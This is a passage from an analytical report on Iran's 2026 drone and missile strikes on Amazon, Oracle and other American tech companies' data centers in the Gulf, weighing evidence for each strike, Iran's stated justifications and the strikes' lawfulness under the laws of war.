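Iran could have hit one data center by accident. The Record reported that Iran was firing at airports, hotels, and oil and gas sites across the Gulf. Air defenses can knock a drone off course, and data centers are very large buildings. AWS's early mention of "objects" left open the possibility that wreckage from an intercepted drone had started the first fire. The later phrase "directly struck" makes falling wreckage less likely, but it does not establish where the drone was heading.

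The three strikes together are much harder to explain as accidents than any one of them alone. AWS places its zones well apart, yet drones directly hit buildings in two of its three UAE zones within about a day, and another landed beside an AWS site in a different country.

The timing also suggests planning, though less strongly. AWS began investigating the Bahrain failure and the second UAE failure three minutes apart. Iran may have coordinated attacks on Amazon that morning, but it was already attacking both countries, and a large wave of drones could have caused damage in both at about the same time. The time a zone fails may also differ from the time of the strike.

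Iran's own claim is limited evidence that it deliberately targeted Amazon. According to Tom's Hardware, the IRGC said that it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS declined to comment. The article's headline says that Iran "confirms" it targeted Amazon, but an armed force has good reason to present a lucky hit as a precise one, and the IRGC had already made at least one claim in this war that American officials denied. The Bahrain site was also the only one of the three that the drones did not hit directly.

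Iran's later behavior is stronger evidence that the strikes were deliberate. Ten days after the first strike, Tasnim's list of targets included the damaged Amazon sites in the UAE, and AWS's operations in Bahrain came under attack again. Iran might have hit Amazon by accident on 1 March and then decided that it made a useful target, but the strikes on the two UAE sites were probably deliberate. The evidence that Iran meant to hit Amazon in Bahrain is weaker, because it rests on a near miss and Iran's own claim.

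## Which later strikes on American tech sites are confirmed?

After the first days of March, every confirmed Iranian strike on an American tech company's data centers in the Gulf was in Bahrain and involved Amazon. Drone activity disrupted AWS there on 23 March. On 1 April an attack started a fire at a site that reportedly held AWS equipment. Satellite images show damage at two more sites after attacks in July. The IRGC claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government denied it. There is no good evidence of a strike on any Gulf site belonging to Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia or Palantir.

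Some of Amazon's equipment in Bahrain was in buildings run by Batelco, the country's main telecommunications company. A strike "on Amazon" could therefore damage a Bahraini company's property, and Bahrain could report it without mentioning Amazon.

### 23 March: AWS in Bahrain fails again

The most precise record of the failure is *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an outage log kept by Alkira, an AWS customer that connects business networks to the cloud. It says that a second Bahrain zone began having problems on 23 March at 13:07 UTC, just after 4 pm in Bahrain. The first zone had been down since the start of the month. The internet company Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) also dates the new disruption to 23 March and says it followed further drone activity.

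Amazon confirmed that its Bahrain region "has been disrupted as a result of the ongoing conflict". It did not say whether a drone had hit one of its buildings or struck nearby, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, which draws on Reuters. The next day, a spokesperson told AFP that the disruption was continuing, but gave no location and did not describe any damage, Arab News reported in *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

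Bahrain's civil defense service reported putting out a fire at a company's facility around that time and blamed "Iranian aggression". The facility might have been the AWS site, but officials did not name the company, and Arab Times' *Bahrain Civil Defence Extinguishes Fire After Reported Iranian Attack* (2026) noted that falling debris could have started the fire. Bahrain was under attack in many places that month, so the timing alone does not show that the fire was at the AWS site.

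It is also unclear how badly the second zone failed. On 25 March MongoDB was still telling customers that, according to AWS, only one Bahrain zone was impaired. This may have been out of date, because MongoDB had used almost the same sentence since early March. The next day it changed the notice to say that databases in Bahrain could not be modified and might not work normally. AWS later dated the second zone's disruption to April. Perhaps the zone faltered on 23 March, partly recovered, and then failed permanently the following week.

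The disruption is confirmed, as is its connection to the war. A direct hit on an AWS building that day is not.

### 1 April: the fire at a Batelco site

On 1 April, Bahrain's Interior Ministry posted that civil defense teams were fighting a fire "in a facility of a company as a result of the Iranian aggression" (Virgin Radio Dubai, 2026). The post did not name the company or mention casualties.

Local media identified the site as Batelco's headquarters in Hamala and said missiles had hit it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*). The Financial Times also placed the strike at Batelco's headquarters, according to Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). The newspaper based its report of damage to Amazon's operations on one unnamed person familiar with the situation (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in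 Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

The outage records fit this account. By 16:02 UTC on 1 April, MongoDB was describing its customers' systems in Bahrain as "not operational", a worse status than any it had reported in March. Customers could no longer move their databases out of Bahrain or restore them from backups held there.

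On 2 April, the IRGC said it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain in response to "yesterday's assassinations". It called this its first action against the technology companies it had threatened on 31 March. The Express Tribune reported the statement in *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain* (2026).

The timing does not match that explanation. The IRGC's threat was to take effect at 16:30 UTC on 1 April, but Kanchwala's report of the Batelco strike was online by 10:07 UTC, more than six hours earlier. Either the IRGC attacked before its stated start time and later presented the strike as retaliation, or it hit a second Amazon site overnight. The first is more likely, because there is little sign of a second strike.

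The IRGC also said that Amazon was leaving the region "according to the company's own statement". Amazon had asked its customers to move their work elsewhere, but in the same statement it mentioned its continuing "recovery efforts" in Bahrain.

Bahrain's government acknowledged an Iranian attack on a company's site there on 1 April, so that attack is confirmed. There is strong evidence that the site was Batelco's and that AWS equipment there was damaged, though neither company has said so publicly. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* goes too far in stating that Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco. The claim that the center was "destroyed" is doubtful, because the IRGC claimed to destroy Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain again in July.

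### 2 and 4 April: two different reports about Oracle

The IRGC also said on 2 April that it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, recorded that Iranian media attributed the claim to the IRGC's naval command. The longer IRGC statement about Amazon, as The Express Tribune printed it, does not mention Oracle.

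That evening, Dubai's government media office denied that the IRGC had launched or even attempted such an attack, calling the reports "fake news" with no basis in fact (Ata and Hilotin, *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*).

Two days later the same office acknowledged damage to an Oracle building in Dubai, where fragments of an intercepted projectile had struck the facade without causing injuries or fire. This comes from GDELT Cloud's *Debris from intercepted Iranian projectile hits Oracle office in Dubai* (2026), an entry that software compiled from two news articles, so it is weaker evidence than the original statement would be.

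The IRGC's claim was about a data center on 2 April, whereas the debris hit an office on 4 April, so the second announcement does not mean that the first was false. The damage also does not show that Iran was aiming at Oracle, because debris falls wherever an interception sends it.

Dubai's denial of the first report does not settle the matter, because its economy depends on its reputation as a safe place to do business. But Dubai did acknowledge minor damage to an Oracle building two days later, and nobody has produced evidence of a hit on the data center. The 2 April strike remains a claim, and probably did not happen as the IRGC described it. The host government has confirmed the debris damage of 4 April, though we have that confirmation only at second hand.

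### July: damage at two sites in Bahrain

The IRGC again struck infrastructure used by Amazon during the American bombing campaign of July. METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Sat 18th July 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of security incidents, records a hit on a Batelco data center in Askar that houses servers used by AWS. The IRGC called its target that day an "enemy information data center" without mentioning Amazon.

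The IRGC named Amazon three days later, on 21 July, when it said its Aerospace Force had used several cruise missiles to destroy the company's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to Kamiar's *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC called the attack retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. METIS's *Missile event in Bahrain on Tue 21st July 2026* (2026) places this attack at Askar too, so the target was apparently the same Batelco building as before.

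On 22 July the IRGC claimed another attack on an Amazon data center. On 24 July it said it had destroyed an Amazon "intelligence data center" that supplied information to the American military, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait, and Bahrain* (2026). METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026) places both claimed attacks at an Amazon data center in Zallaq. On 24 July the IRGC spoke of destroying the center's "remnants".

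Bahrain, the United States and Amazon did not immediately respond to the claim of 21 July, and Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) noted that nobody could verify it independently. Amazon and Bahrain also did not respond on 24 July.

The trade news site ICT Business reported that images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites showed damage at Askar and Zallaq. The IRGC had also given its own images of the damage to Tasnim, but the European images are much stronger evidence because Iran did not control them. Citing the conflict monitor ACLED, ICT Business dates the strikes to 18 and 21 July at Askar and 24 July at Zallaq.

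The images confirm damage but not destruction. Sentinel-2's sharpest images have pixels 10 meters across, so they can show a burned roof or a collapsed section of a large building but not the condition of the servers inside. The satellites pass over a given place only every few days, so their images could easily fail to distinguish one attack on Askar from two attacks three days apart. The dates depend on the monitors, which rely partly on IRGC announcements. METIS warns that it cannot check its sources' accuracy in real time.

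Tom's Hardware observed that the July attacks had no visible effect on Amazon's services, and BTW Media reported that AWS's status page showed no new effect. The Bahrain region had been unavailable since April, so there was little left to interrupt, and the lack of a new effect is not evidence that the missiles missed.

The strikes may still have harmed customers whose data was stored in those buildings. New damage in July would help explain why AWS had given up on that data by September. But AWS has not said so, and MongoDB already had no way to recover its customers' data there before July.

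The satellite images are enough to confirm that Iranian strikes damaged both sites in July. It is not confirmed that Iran destroyed either site, and no independent evidence supports the claim of a separate attack on 22 July.

### Other companies and later months

The only known claim of a strike on Microsoft in the Gulf is a vague one that Fars made in early March. No company, government or independent monitor has backed it up. There is no specific Iranian claim of a strike on Google, IBM, Nvidia or Palantir.

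The broadest independent count is ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026). It counts at least 172 attacks by Iran and Iranian-backed groups in Iraq against non-military infrastructure in the six Gulf Arab states between 28 February and 30 July. Of these, 32 fell into a category that combines data centers with factories, financial centers and high-rise buildings. The article names no site belonging to any of the five companies, but a category that broad could include a minor incident at one of their offices.

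ACLED's count also makes it unlikely that data centers in the UAE were hit again after the spring. ACLED found 47 attacks on the UAE's non-military infrastructure before the April ceasefire, two between then and the signing of the June memorandum, and none from then until the end of July. It attributes the drop to the UAE's more conciliatory approach to Tehran. Bahrain had seven such attacks between the signing and the end of July, and the three July hits that ICT Business lists would account for nearly half of them.

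The trouble in AWS's third UAE zone remains unexplained, and nobody has publicly dated a strike on it. Traffic to the UAE region stayed low throughout the second quarter, according to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference*, but this could be due to customers following AWS's advice to leave rather than to further damage. If Iran did hit the third zone, it probably did so before 8 April.

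There is no known strike on an American technology site between 24 July and early December. The evidence for those months is thinner because ACLED's count stops at the end of July, and a small or unannounced incident could have gone unnoticed.

bne IntelliNews reports that the IRGC claimed a strike on Amazon's Bahrain data center on 4 March. MongoDB's log lists no new failure there that week, so the IRGC was most likely taking credit for the known strike two days earlier.

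### Why the strikes were hard to verify

Bahrain's military told people not to film or photograph military operations or debris sites, to avoid spreading unverified information, and to rely on official channels, HSE Review (2026) reported in April. Those instructions can protect lives and keep an attacker from learning where its missiles landed. They also left outsiders with less of the evidence they often use to check an attack, such as a bystander's video showing a recognizable building. The public therefore depended more on the government, which confirmed a fire but did not say whose building was burning.

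Amazon was similarly guarded. It confirmed the first strikes in some detail, but its later statements were mainly about the state of its service. A cloud company has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker assess the damage, and it may not control what a partner like Batelco discloses about a shared building.

Outage data provided some of the missing evidence in the spring. Cloudflare recorded its own failed connections to both AWS regions in early March, which is evidence independent of Amazon. Status pages from companies like MongoDB are less independent because they often repeat information from AWS. Outage data also cannot reveal a strike on a region that is already offline, as Bahrain's was in July.

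Satellite images then became the best evidence, but only when their origin was clear. On 24 July, Iranian media published a satellite image that appeared to show missile damage at an air base in Kuwait, but the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, could not confirm that it was genuine. The IRGC's images of the Bahrain data centers would have been just as hard to confirm without the European images.

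### Claimed and confirmed strikes

The table covers the known incidents and claims from 1 March to early December 2026. "Operator" means the company running the site, because it is unclear who owns some of the buildings.

| Date | Site | Operator | Iranian claim | Confirmation | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two data centers in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Amazon | IRGC said it targeted the Bahrain site | **Confirmed** by AWS | Fire, structural and water damage; three zones impaired |
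| Early March | Unspecified Microsoft site | Microsoft | Fars claimed a strike | **Unconfirmed** | None known |
| 23 March | AWS in Bahrain, exact site undisclosed | Unclear | None known | **Disruption confirmed** by Amazon; direct hit unconfirmed | Problems in a second zone |
| 1 April | Batelco headquarters, Hamala, Bahrain | Batelco, reportedly hosting AWS | IRGC said it destroyed Amazon's center | **Attack confirmed** by Bahrain; site and AWS damage reported by the media | Fire; AWS region unavailable |
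| 2 April | Data center in Dubai | Oracle | IRGC claimed a strike | **Unconfirmed**; Dubai denied it | None known |
| 4 April | Office in Dubai | Oracle | None known | **Debris confirmed** by Dubai, at second hand; no evidence that Oracle was the target | Minor facade damage |
| 18 and 21 July | Data center in Askar, Bahrain | Batelco, hosting AWS | IRGC claimed both attacks and said the second destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure | **Damage confirmed** by satellite images; dates from monitors | Visible damage, extent unknown |
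| 22 July | Data center in Zallaq, Bahrain | Amazon | IRGC claimed a strike | **Unconfirmed** as a separate attack | None known separately |
| 24 July | Data center in Zallaq, Bahrain | Amazon | IRGC said it destroyed the "remnants" | **Damage confirmed** by satellite images; date from monitors | Visible damage, extent unknown |

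## How did Iranian officials justify attacking tech companies?

Iranian officials said that Amazon's data centers supported enemy forces, that American technology companies helped to kill Iranians, and that attacks on Iran's banks and industry justified retaliation. The companies hold large military contracts, and American forces reportedly used AI to help choose targets in Iran. But nobody has published proof that any Gulf data center Iran hit was doing military work for the United States or Israel. The attack on an Iranian bank that officials cited in March cannot have prompted the first strikes on Amazon, because it came ten days after them.

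### Did the data centers support enemy forces?

Fars gave the first explanation for the Bahrain strike, on Telegram. It said Iran had targeted the site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. The Intercept (2026) attributes similar words to Iranian state television but says the purpose was to highlight that role. RUSI and Desmarais also use "identify" or "identifying".

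The choice of verb matters because Iran could highlight the data centers' role only if it already knew what that role was, whereas identifying it suggests that Iran was still trying to find out. Iran might have hoped to knock out a site and see whether American or Israeli operations suffered. RUSI thought such attacks could yield this kind of information. It also thought it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether either country used the sites for military work, which would mean that Iran attacked on a suspicion.

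Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* attributes to the IRGC the claim that AWS hosted American military work in Bahrain. That is a paraphrase, and the wording from Fars is less definite.

By July the IRGC was making its accusations without qualification. When it claimed the 24 July strike, it said the Amazon site played "a major role in completing information" for the American military, NDTV reported. No public evidence supports this. AWS's Bahrain region had been unavailable since April, so the site was an unlikely source of fresh intelligence unless it also held separate equipment that AWS never mentioned.

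NDTV also reports Tehran's general position that it may attack any facility in the Middle East that American forces use for strikes on Iran. By that standard, it matters whether American forces used these buildings.

### Where the Pentagon keeps its cloud data

The Pentagon's contracting rules, known as DFARS, make it unlikely that the companies' Gulf data centers stored Pentagon data. DFARS's *239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas* requires cloud companies to keep the department's data on American territory or on the Pentagon's own premises unless an official authorizes another location. The standard contract clause, *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), also requires written notice to the company before it can use that location. The Pentagon could have approved an Amazon building in Bahrain, but only as an exception.

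Klonowska and Schmitt, specialists in the law of war, wrote in Just Security on 12 March that moving such data to Amazon's Gulf sites would require special authorization, and that they did not know whether anyone had granted it. Dennis Murphy, a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech, quotes them in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

AWS's description of its military business fits the rules. Its *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* says the Pentagon's authorizations cover AWS regions within the continental United States, and it lists no region in the Gulf. Ordinary American regions may hold public and some less sensitive military data. Controlled but unclassified data goes to a separate government cloud, and secret data goes to the AWS Secret Region.

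The damaged sites could still have had some military connection. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs the technology company Zephr.xyz, said in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that AWS keeps sensitive and classified government work in the United States, but that there "certainly could be contractor and non-operational data" at the damaged sites. The location rule allows this because it covers government data, not a contractor's own business records. For example, a company that repairs vehicles at an American base in Bahrain could keep its payroll on Amazon's local servers. Losing that payroll would inconvenience the company but hardly affect the bombing of Iran.

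The Gulf states' own armed forces are a bigger gap in the evidence because the Pentagon's rules do not bind them. DefenseScoop found company publications suggesting that Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data to the AWS region there since 2019. There is no public information on how much of that data, if any, was military. If Bahrain had been running air defense or intelligence systems on AWS and sharing the results with American forces, Iran would have had a stronger argument than the one it made.

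DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the three sites hit in early March had supported any American government or military work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond. AWS says it cannot disclose many of its military customers, so its response does not amount to an admission. The company also may not know everything its customers do. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves".

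At most, the public record supports the claim that contractors or Gulf governments may have kept some data of military interest at the damaged sites. There is no proof that American or Israeli forces ran operations from those sites, and the Pentagon's rules make it unlikely that American forces did.

### AI targeting and Amazon's cloud

The best evidence for Iran's argument concerns Amazon as a company. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites Washington Post reporting that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of a system that helped select more than 1,000 targets in Iran during the first 24 hours of the war. Claude worked with Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and logistics software, and human analysts checked the output in life-and-death situations.

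RUSI says that AWS hosts Maven. If it does, Amazon's cloud probably did some of the computing behind the bombing of Iran, and Iranian officials were right that the company was helping the other side fight.

Muhammad Saad goes further in Responsible Statecraft, arguing that the cloud that hosted Gulf banks was "processing targeting data" at the same time. This is true only in the sense that AWS sold both services. AWS can store a bank's records in the UAE and a target list in Virginia, in separate buildings and on separate networks.

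The available details suggest that the American military's use of Claude runs on servers in the United States. Murphy writes that when American service members use Claude, it usually runs in a secure AWS cloud that holds secret government data. AWS lists its Secret Region among its regions in the continental United States. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* says instead that the military uses AWS for the unclassified version of Claude, but the regions approved for unclassified military data are also in the United States. The United States did not disclose whether the March strikes affected its operations.

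*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) treats the Iranian strikes on Amazon and the American use of AI to find targets as "linked but distinct" episodes. Iran's argument holds only if they are the same episode, meaning that the targeting was done in the buildings its drones hit.

Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*, which is very critical of the companies, adds two practical doubts. Some military AI runs on small computers carried by drones and other equipment, so it does not always need a distant data center. The article also argues that the United States would be foolish to let Iran disrupt its operations by bombing exposed commercial buildings nearby. This second argument rests only on common sense, and armies sometimes make foolish decisions, but it is consistent with the Pentagon's rules.

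### Did the companies help to kill Iranians?

In its statement of 31 March, the IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of being the "main element in designing and tracking assassination targets", as translated in Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026). It also said that several Iranians had died that day in attacks by the United States and Israel. SUCH TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that the IRGC described the companies as espionage entities. Two days after the statement, the IRGC called them "American intelligence companies specializing in information technology", according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

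Iran's Supreme Leader, IRGC commander-in-chief Mohammad Pakpour and other senior figures had been killed by the end of March, Voice7 News reported. The companies' work for the American and Israeli militaries is also well documented, although little of it is known to happen in the Gulf.

| Company | Documented military work | Where it is known to run |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pentagon cloud contract; Israel's Project Nimbus; hosting Maven | Pentagon-approved regions in the continental United States |
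| Google | Pentagon cloud contract; Project Nimbus | Public cloud and isolated networks, sites undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Pentagon cloud contract | Pentagon-only regions in Iowa and Virginia |
| Oracle | Pentagon cloud contract | Pentagon-only sites in Illinois, Arizona and Virginia |
| Palantir | Maven; partnership with Israel | Maven runs on AWS, site undisclosed |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which is worth up to $9 billion. The Intercept reports that the work includes processing classified data, which the government wants kept apart from civilian systems. Some of the companies have therefore built Pentagon-only sites.

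Project Nimbus is an Israeli government contract under which Amazon and Google supply cloud services to civilian agencies, the Ministry of Defense and state-owned weapons companies. The Intercept reported that Google executives privately worried they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using the service. Amazon has had a cloud region in Israel since 2023, so Israel's military has no obvious reason to keep its data in Bahrain or the UAE.

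Palantir fits the IRGC's accusation best. Its software helps choose military targets, and according to Ynet News' *After Amazon data center strike, Iran threatens Google, Microsoft and Nvidia*, it has confirmed a partnership to supply Israel with technology for "operational missions". bne IntelliNews wrote that Palantir was widely reported to be providing targeting and battlefield analysis in the war. Nvidia's connection is looser. Ynet News points to its chips, which can run software for identifying targets but also run most of the world's chatbots.

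The IRGC called the companies the "main element" in assassinations, which goes well beyond this evidence. None of this reporting connects a named company's product to the killing of a particular Iranian official. Choosing 1,000 targets for a bombing campaign is also a different task from tracking down one general, which may depend as much on informants and intercepted calls as on software.

The IRGC also applied the accusation inconsistently. The 31 March list included Tesla but not Amazon, even though Amazon had a Pentagon contract and a share of Nimbus, and reportedly helped host Maven. Yet Amazon was the first company the IRGC then claimed to have punished.

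By the IRGC's reasoning, Oracle's work for the Pentagon would make an Oracle office in Dubai a target even if everyone inside were selling accounting software to hotels. Under the laws of war, however, whether a building is a lawful target depends on what the building itself contributes to military action. That is much harder for Iran to show, even if its accusation against the company is well founded.

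### The Bank Sepah strike

On 11 March, Iranian officials began to argue that their enemies had widened the war first. Early that morning a missile hit a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah. Accounts differ on what the building was:

- **A data center**, according to The Jerusalem Post.
- **A "digital security center"**, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026), from an opposition broadcaster in London. It said the strike had destroyed the building.
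- **An administrative building**, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr, which Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) cites.
- **A bank branch**, according to Foreign Minister Araghchi, who wrote that the attackers had bombed it "while full of employees". Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* reproduces the post.

Some of these descriptions could fit the same building. The attack came before dawn, when a branch would normally be empty. But The Jerusalem Post cites Iran International as saying the bank was processing military salaries at the time, so staff may well have been working overnight. Iranian media reported deaths, but neither they nor Araghchi gave a number, according to AFP's *Iran military says will hit US, Israeli economic targets in region* (2026).

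It is also unclear who fired the missile. Zolfaghari, Khatam al-Anbiya's spokesman, blamed the United States and Israel, while Shafaq News attributed the strike to Israel alone.

The bank had a military role, which Iranian officials played down. The Jerusalem Post says the bank is largely responsible for paying the salaries of Iran's armed forces, including the IRGC. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the United States had earlier sanctioned the bank for financing the defense ministry. CSIS writes that the building held salary data for the IRGC and the regular army, and that the strike disrupted their pay.

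Some of that disruption may have had another cause. Services at Bank Sepah and Bank Melli, another state bank, had begun failing the day before, in what The Jerusalem Post called an apparent cyberattack. Iranian media denied any hacking and blamed a "system switch", according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). IranWire thought damage to one site would not normally take down a whole banking network.

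Zolfaghari called the strike "illegitimate" and said it gave Iran "free rein" to hit American and Israeli banks and economic centers. Tasnim extended the argument to technology by referring to an "infrastructure war." Tech Newsday's *U.S. tech companies named as targets in Iran escalation warning* reports that Iran's state broadcaster said the enemy's attacks on financial institutions had widened the categories of infrastructure Iran could treat as legitimate military targets.

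Threatening American data centers looks like retaliation in kind if the building was a data center. Araghchi's description of it as an ordinary branch full of clerks makes the attack sound crueler, but it weakens the comparison because such a branch has less to do with Amazon or Nvidia.

### Could the first strikes have been retaliation?

The first strikes on Amazon came before the attack on Bank Sepah, so they could not have been retaliation for it. Ynet News nevertheless reports that Iranian officials presented the Amazon strikes as "direct retaliation" for the bank attack. The statement it quotes is Zolfaghari's warning of future attacks, so Ynet News probably conflated the two events.

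Goldman, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, gives the opposite account, in which Iran bombed data centers and the United States responded by attacking an Iranian one. The order of events is consistent with this but does not establish the motive, because a bank that pays the IRGC's wages would have been an attractive target even if Iran had never attacked Amazon.

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. If one of those strikes came on the first day of the war, Iran could say that its enemies attacked data centers first. But Fars explained the Bahrain attack by citing military and intelligence activity, and did not mention an earlier attack on an Iranian data center.

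Iran could also call the March strikes retaliation for the war as a whole, which the United States and Israel had begun the day before. That explains why Iran was firing at the Gulf states but not why it chose Amazon, since the same reasoning would apply to an airport, a hotel or a refinery.

### Steel plants and Darkhovin

In late March, American and Israeli forces bombed Iran's two largest steel producers, Mobarakeh Steel in Isfahan and Khuzestan Steel in Ahvaz. Airwars dates an attack on Mobarakeh to 27 March and records civilian casualties and serious damage to the complex's power plants. Khuzestan reportedly stopped production, and one economist estimated the direct losses at $5 billion to $6 billion (Ameri, 2026, *Strikes on Iranian steel mills deal painful blow to economy*). Iranians argued over whether the steel plants' links to state and IRGC finances made them fair targets, or whether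 they were civilian industry that employed thousands of people.

On 2 April, the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters announced a wave of attacks "in response to attacks on Iranian steel industries". The targets it named included steel and aluminum works in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain and factories of the Israeli arms company Rafael, according to AFP's *Iran Claims Strikes On UAE, Bahrain, Israel*. The IRGC's navy separately claimed strikes on Oracle and Amazon, according to Tasnim.

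In a statement on Sepah News, the IRGC said it struck Amazon in retaliation for "assassinations", according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Another IRGC statement that day, quoted in bne IntelliNews, said its response to the killing of Iranians would aim at "disabling the terror machine". Iran therefore seems to have attacked metal plants in retaliation for attacks on its steel plants, and Amazon in retaliation for the killings. The attacks on its steel plants explain the data center strikes only if the whole wave is treated as one operation, as it is in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC launches wave of strikes targeting US and Israeli assets*.

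On Monday 20 July, American forces struck the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. The next day, the IRGC claimed an attack on Amazon and presented it as a response to the strike, according to Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). The IRGC called the facilities at Darkhovin "civilian", and Iran's mission in Vienna asked the UN Security Council and the International Atomic Energy Agency to condemn the American attack. The agency was still reviewing reports of the attack that day and had not independently assessed them, Kamiar wrote.

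This time the American strike came first, but that is weak evidence that it prompted the Iranian attack. Kamiar notes that the two countries had by then been fighting directly for ten days in a row, so almost any Iranian attack would have followed an American one. The Darkhovin strike may explain why Iran attacked on 21 July, but the IRGC was already targeting Amazon's infrastructure and had claimed a hit on a data center in Bahrain on 18 July, two days before Darkhovin. According to Goldman, the IRGC also said on Telegram that it attacked Amazon on 21 July because the company supplied cloud services for American military intelligence.

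| Attack in Iran | Iranian strike or threat | Could it be retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Sepah, 11 March | AWS in the UAE and Bahrain, 1–2 March | No, the strikes on AWS came first |
| Bank Sepah, 11 March | Tasnim's list of 29 sites, 11 March | Yes, though only as a threat |
| Mobarakeh Steel, 27 March | Amazon in Bahrain, 1 April | The dates fit, but the IRGC cited assassinations |
| Darkhovin, 20 July | Data center in Bahrain, 18 July | No, the claimed strike came first |
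| Darkhovin, 20 July | Amazon in Bahrain, 21 July | Yes, though the IRGC also cited military use |

The dates are also a problem for the assassination argument, because the 1 April strike on the Batelco site came hours before the IRGC's threat was due to take effect.

### How analysts judge Iran's case

Some analysts see merit in Iran's justification. Saad blames decisions in Washington and the Gulf, arguing that American strategy had made civilian AI infrastructure inseparable from military operations and that the IRGC's choice of targets followed from this. Saad's argument is persuasive as a description of how Tehran saw the companies, but it assumes that the Gulf sites had a military use, which nobody has shown.

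Goldman writes that Iran "can legitimately claim" data centers are military targets. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, tells Goldman that the same site could hold military data and serve ordinary customers, and that data centers aren't labeled to show their use. Reddie is surely right that an attacker cannot tell from outside. That is a reason for suspicion, but it applies equally to every large data center in the world, including those in countries with no part in the war.

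*Bombs Over Big Tech* accepts the argument that the companies were complicit more readily than the argument that their data centers had military uses. It describes American technology companies as long-standing partners in American and Israeli wars, but acknowledges that nobody knows how the Gulf data centers were being used. It seems right to treat the two arguments separately.

Emily Harding of CSIS rejects Iran's case. She puts "legitimate" in quotation marks, points out that Iran associated the sites with Israel although they belonged to American companies, and accuses Iran of crossing the line between industry and combatants. She wants Washington to treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the United States. Yet she also writes that tech companies "are on the front lines" of modern war, and writes approvingly of their help to Ukraine. Harding disagrees with Tehran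 mostly about whether such work makes a company a fair target, and much less about whether the companies do it.

Other analysts doubt that the stated reasons were the real ones. Gorman told DefenseScoop that Iran was using drones mainly to frighten the region, inflict economic pain and press Washington to stop its strikes. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and that American companies made better targets than Chinese ones because their shares matter to President Trump's economic agenda.

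Murphy suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington, or may have hit data centers simply because it could. Data centers are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own. They made up a small share of the civilian sites that Iranian weapons hit.

Iran could have had several of these motives at once. The economic ones fit the evidence better than the official reasons because they do not require Iran to have known what was on Amazon's servers. They also explain why Iran would attack a region that was already offline, since a burning data center in July could still scare investors. But these motives are analysts' inferences, because the IRGC's statements about Amazon cited military use, assassinations and Darkhovin.

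## Were the data centers and offices lawful targets?

On the public evidence, the data centers and offices were probably not lawful targets. Iran had a strong claim to self-defense against the United States and Israel, but that did not give it a right to bomb Amazon's buildings in the UAE and Bahrain. Nobody has shown that those buildings were used to support enemy forces, and without such use a data center is a civilian object. New facts about a particular building could change this conclusion.

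A lawful attack has to satisfy two separate bodies of law. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force on another state's territory. The law of armed conflict, also called the laws of war, governs what it may hit once fighting has begun. A state acting in self-defense can therefore still commit a war crime.

### Could Iran use force in the UAE and Bahrain at all?

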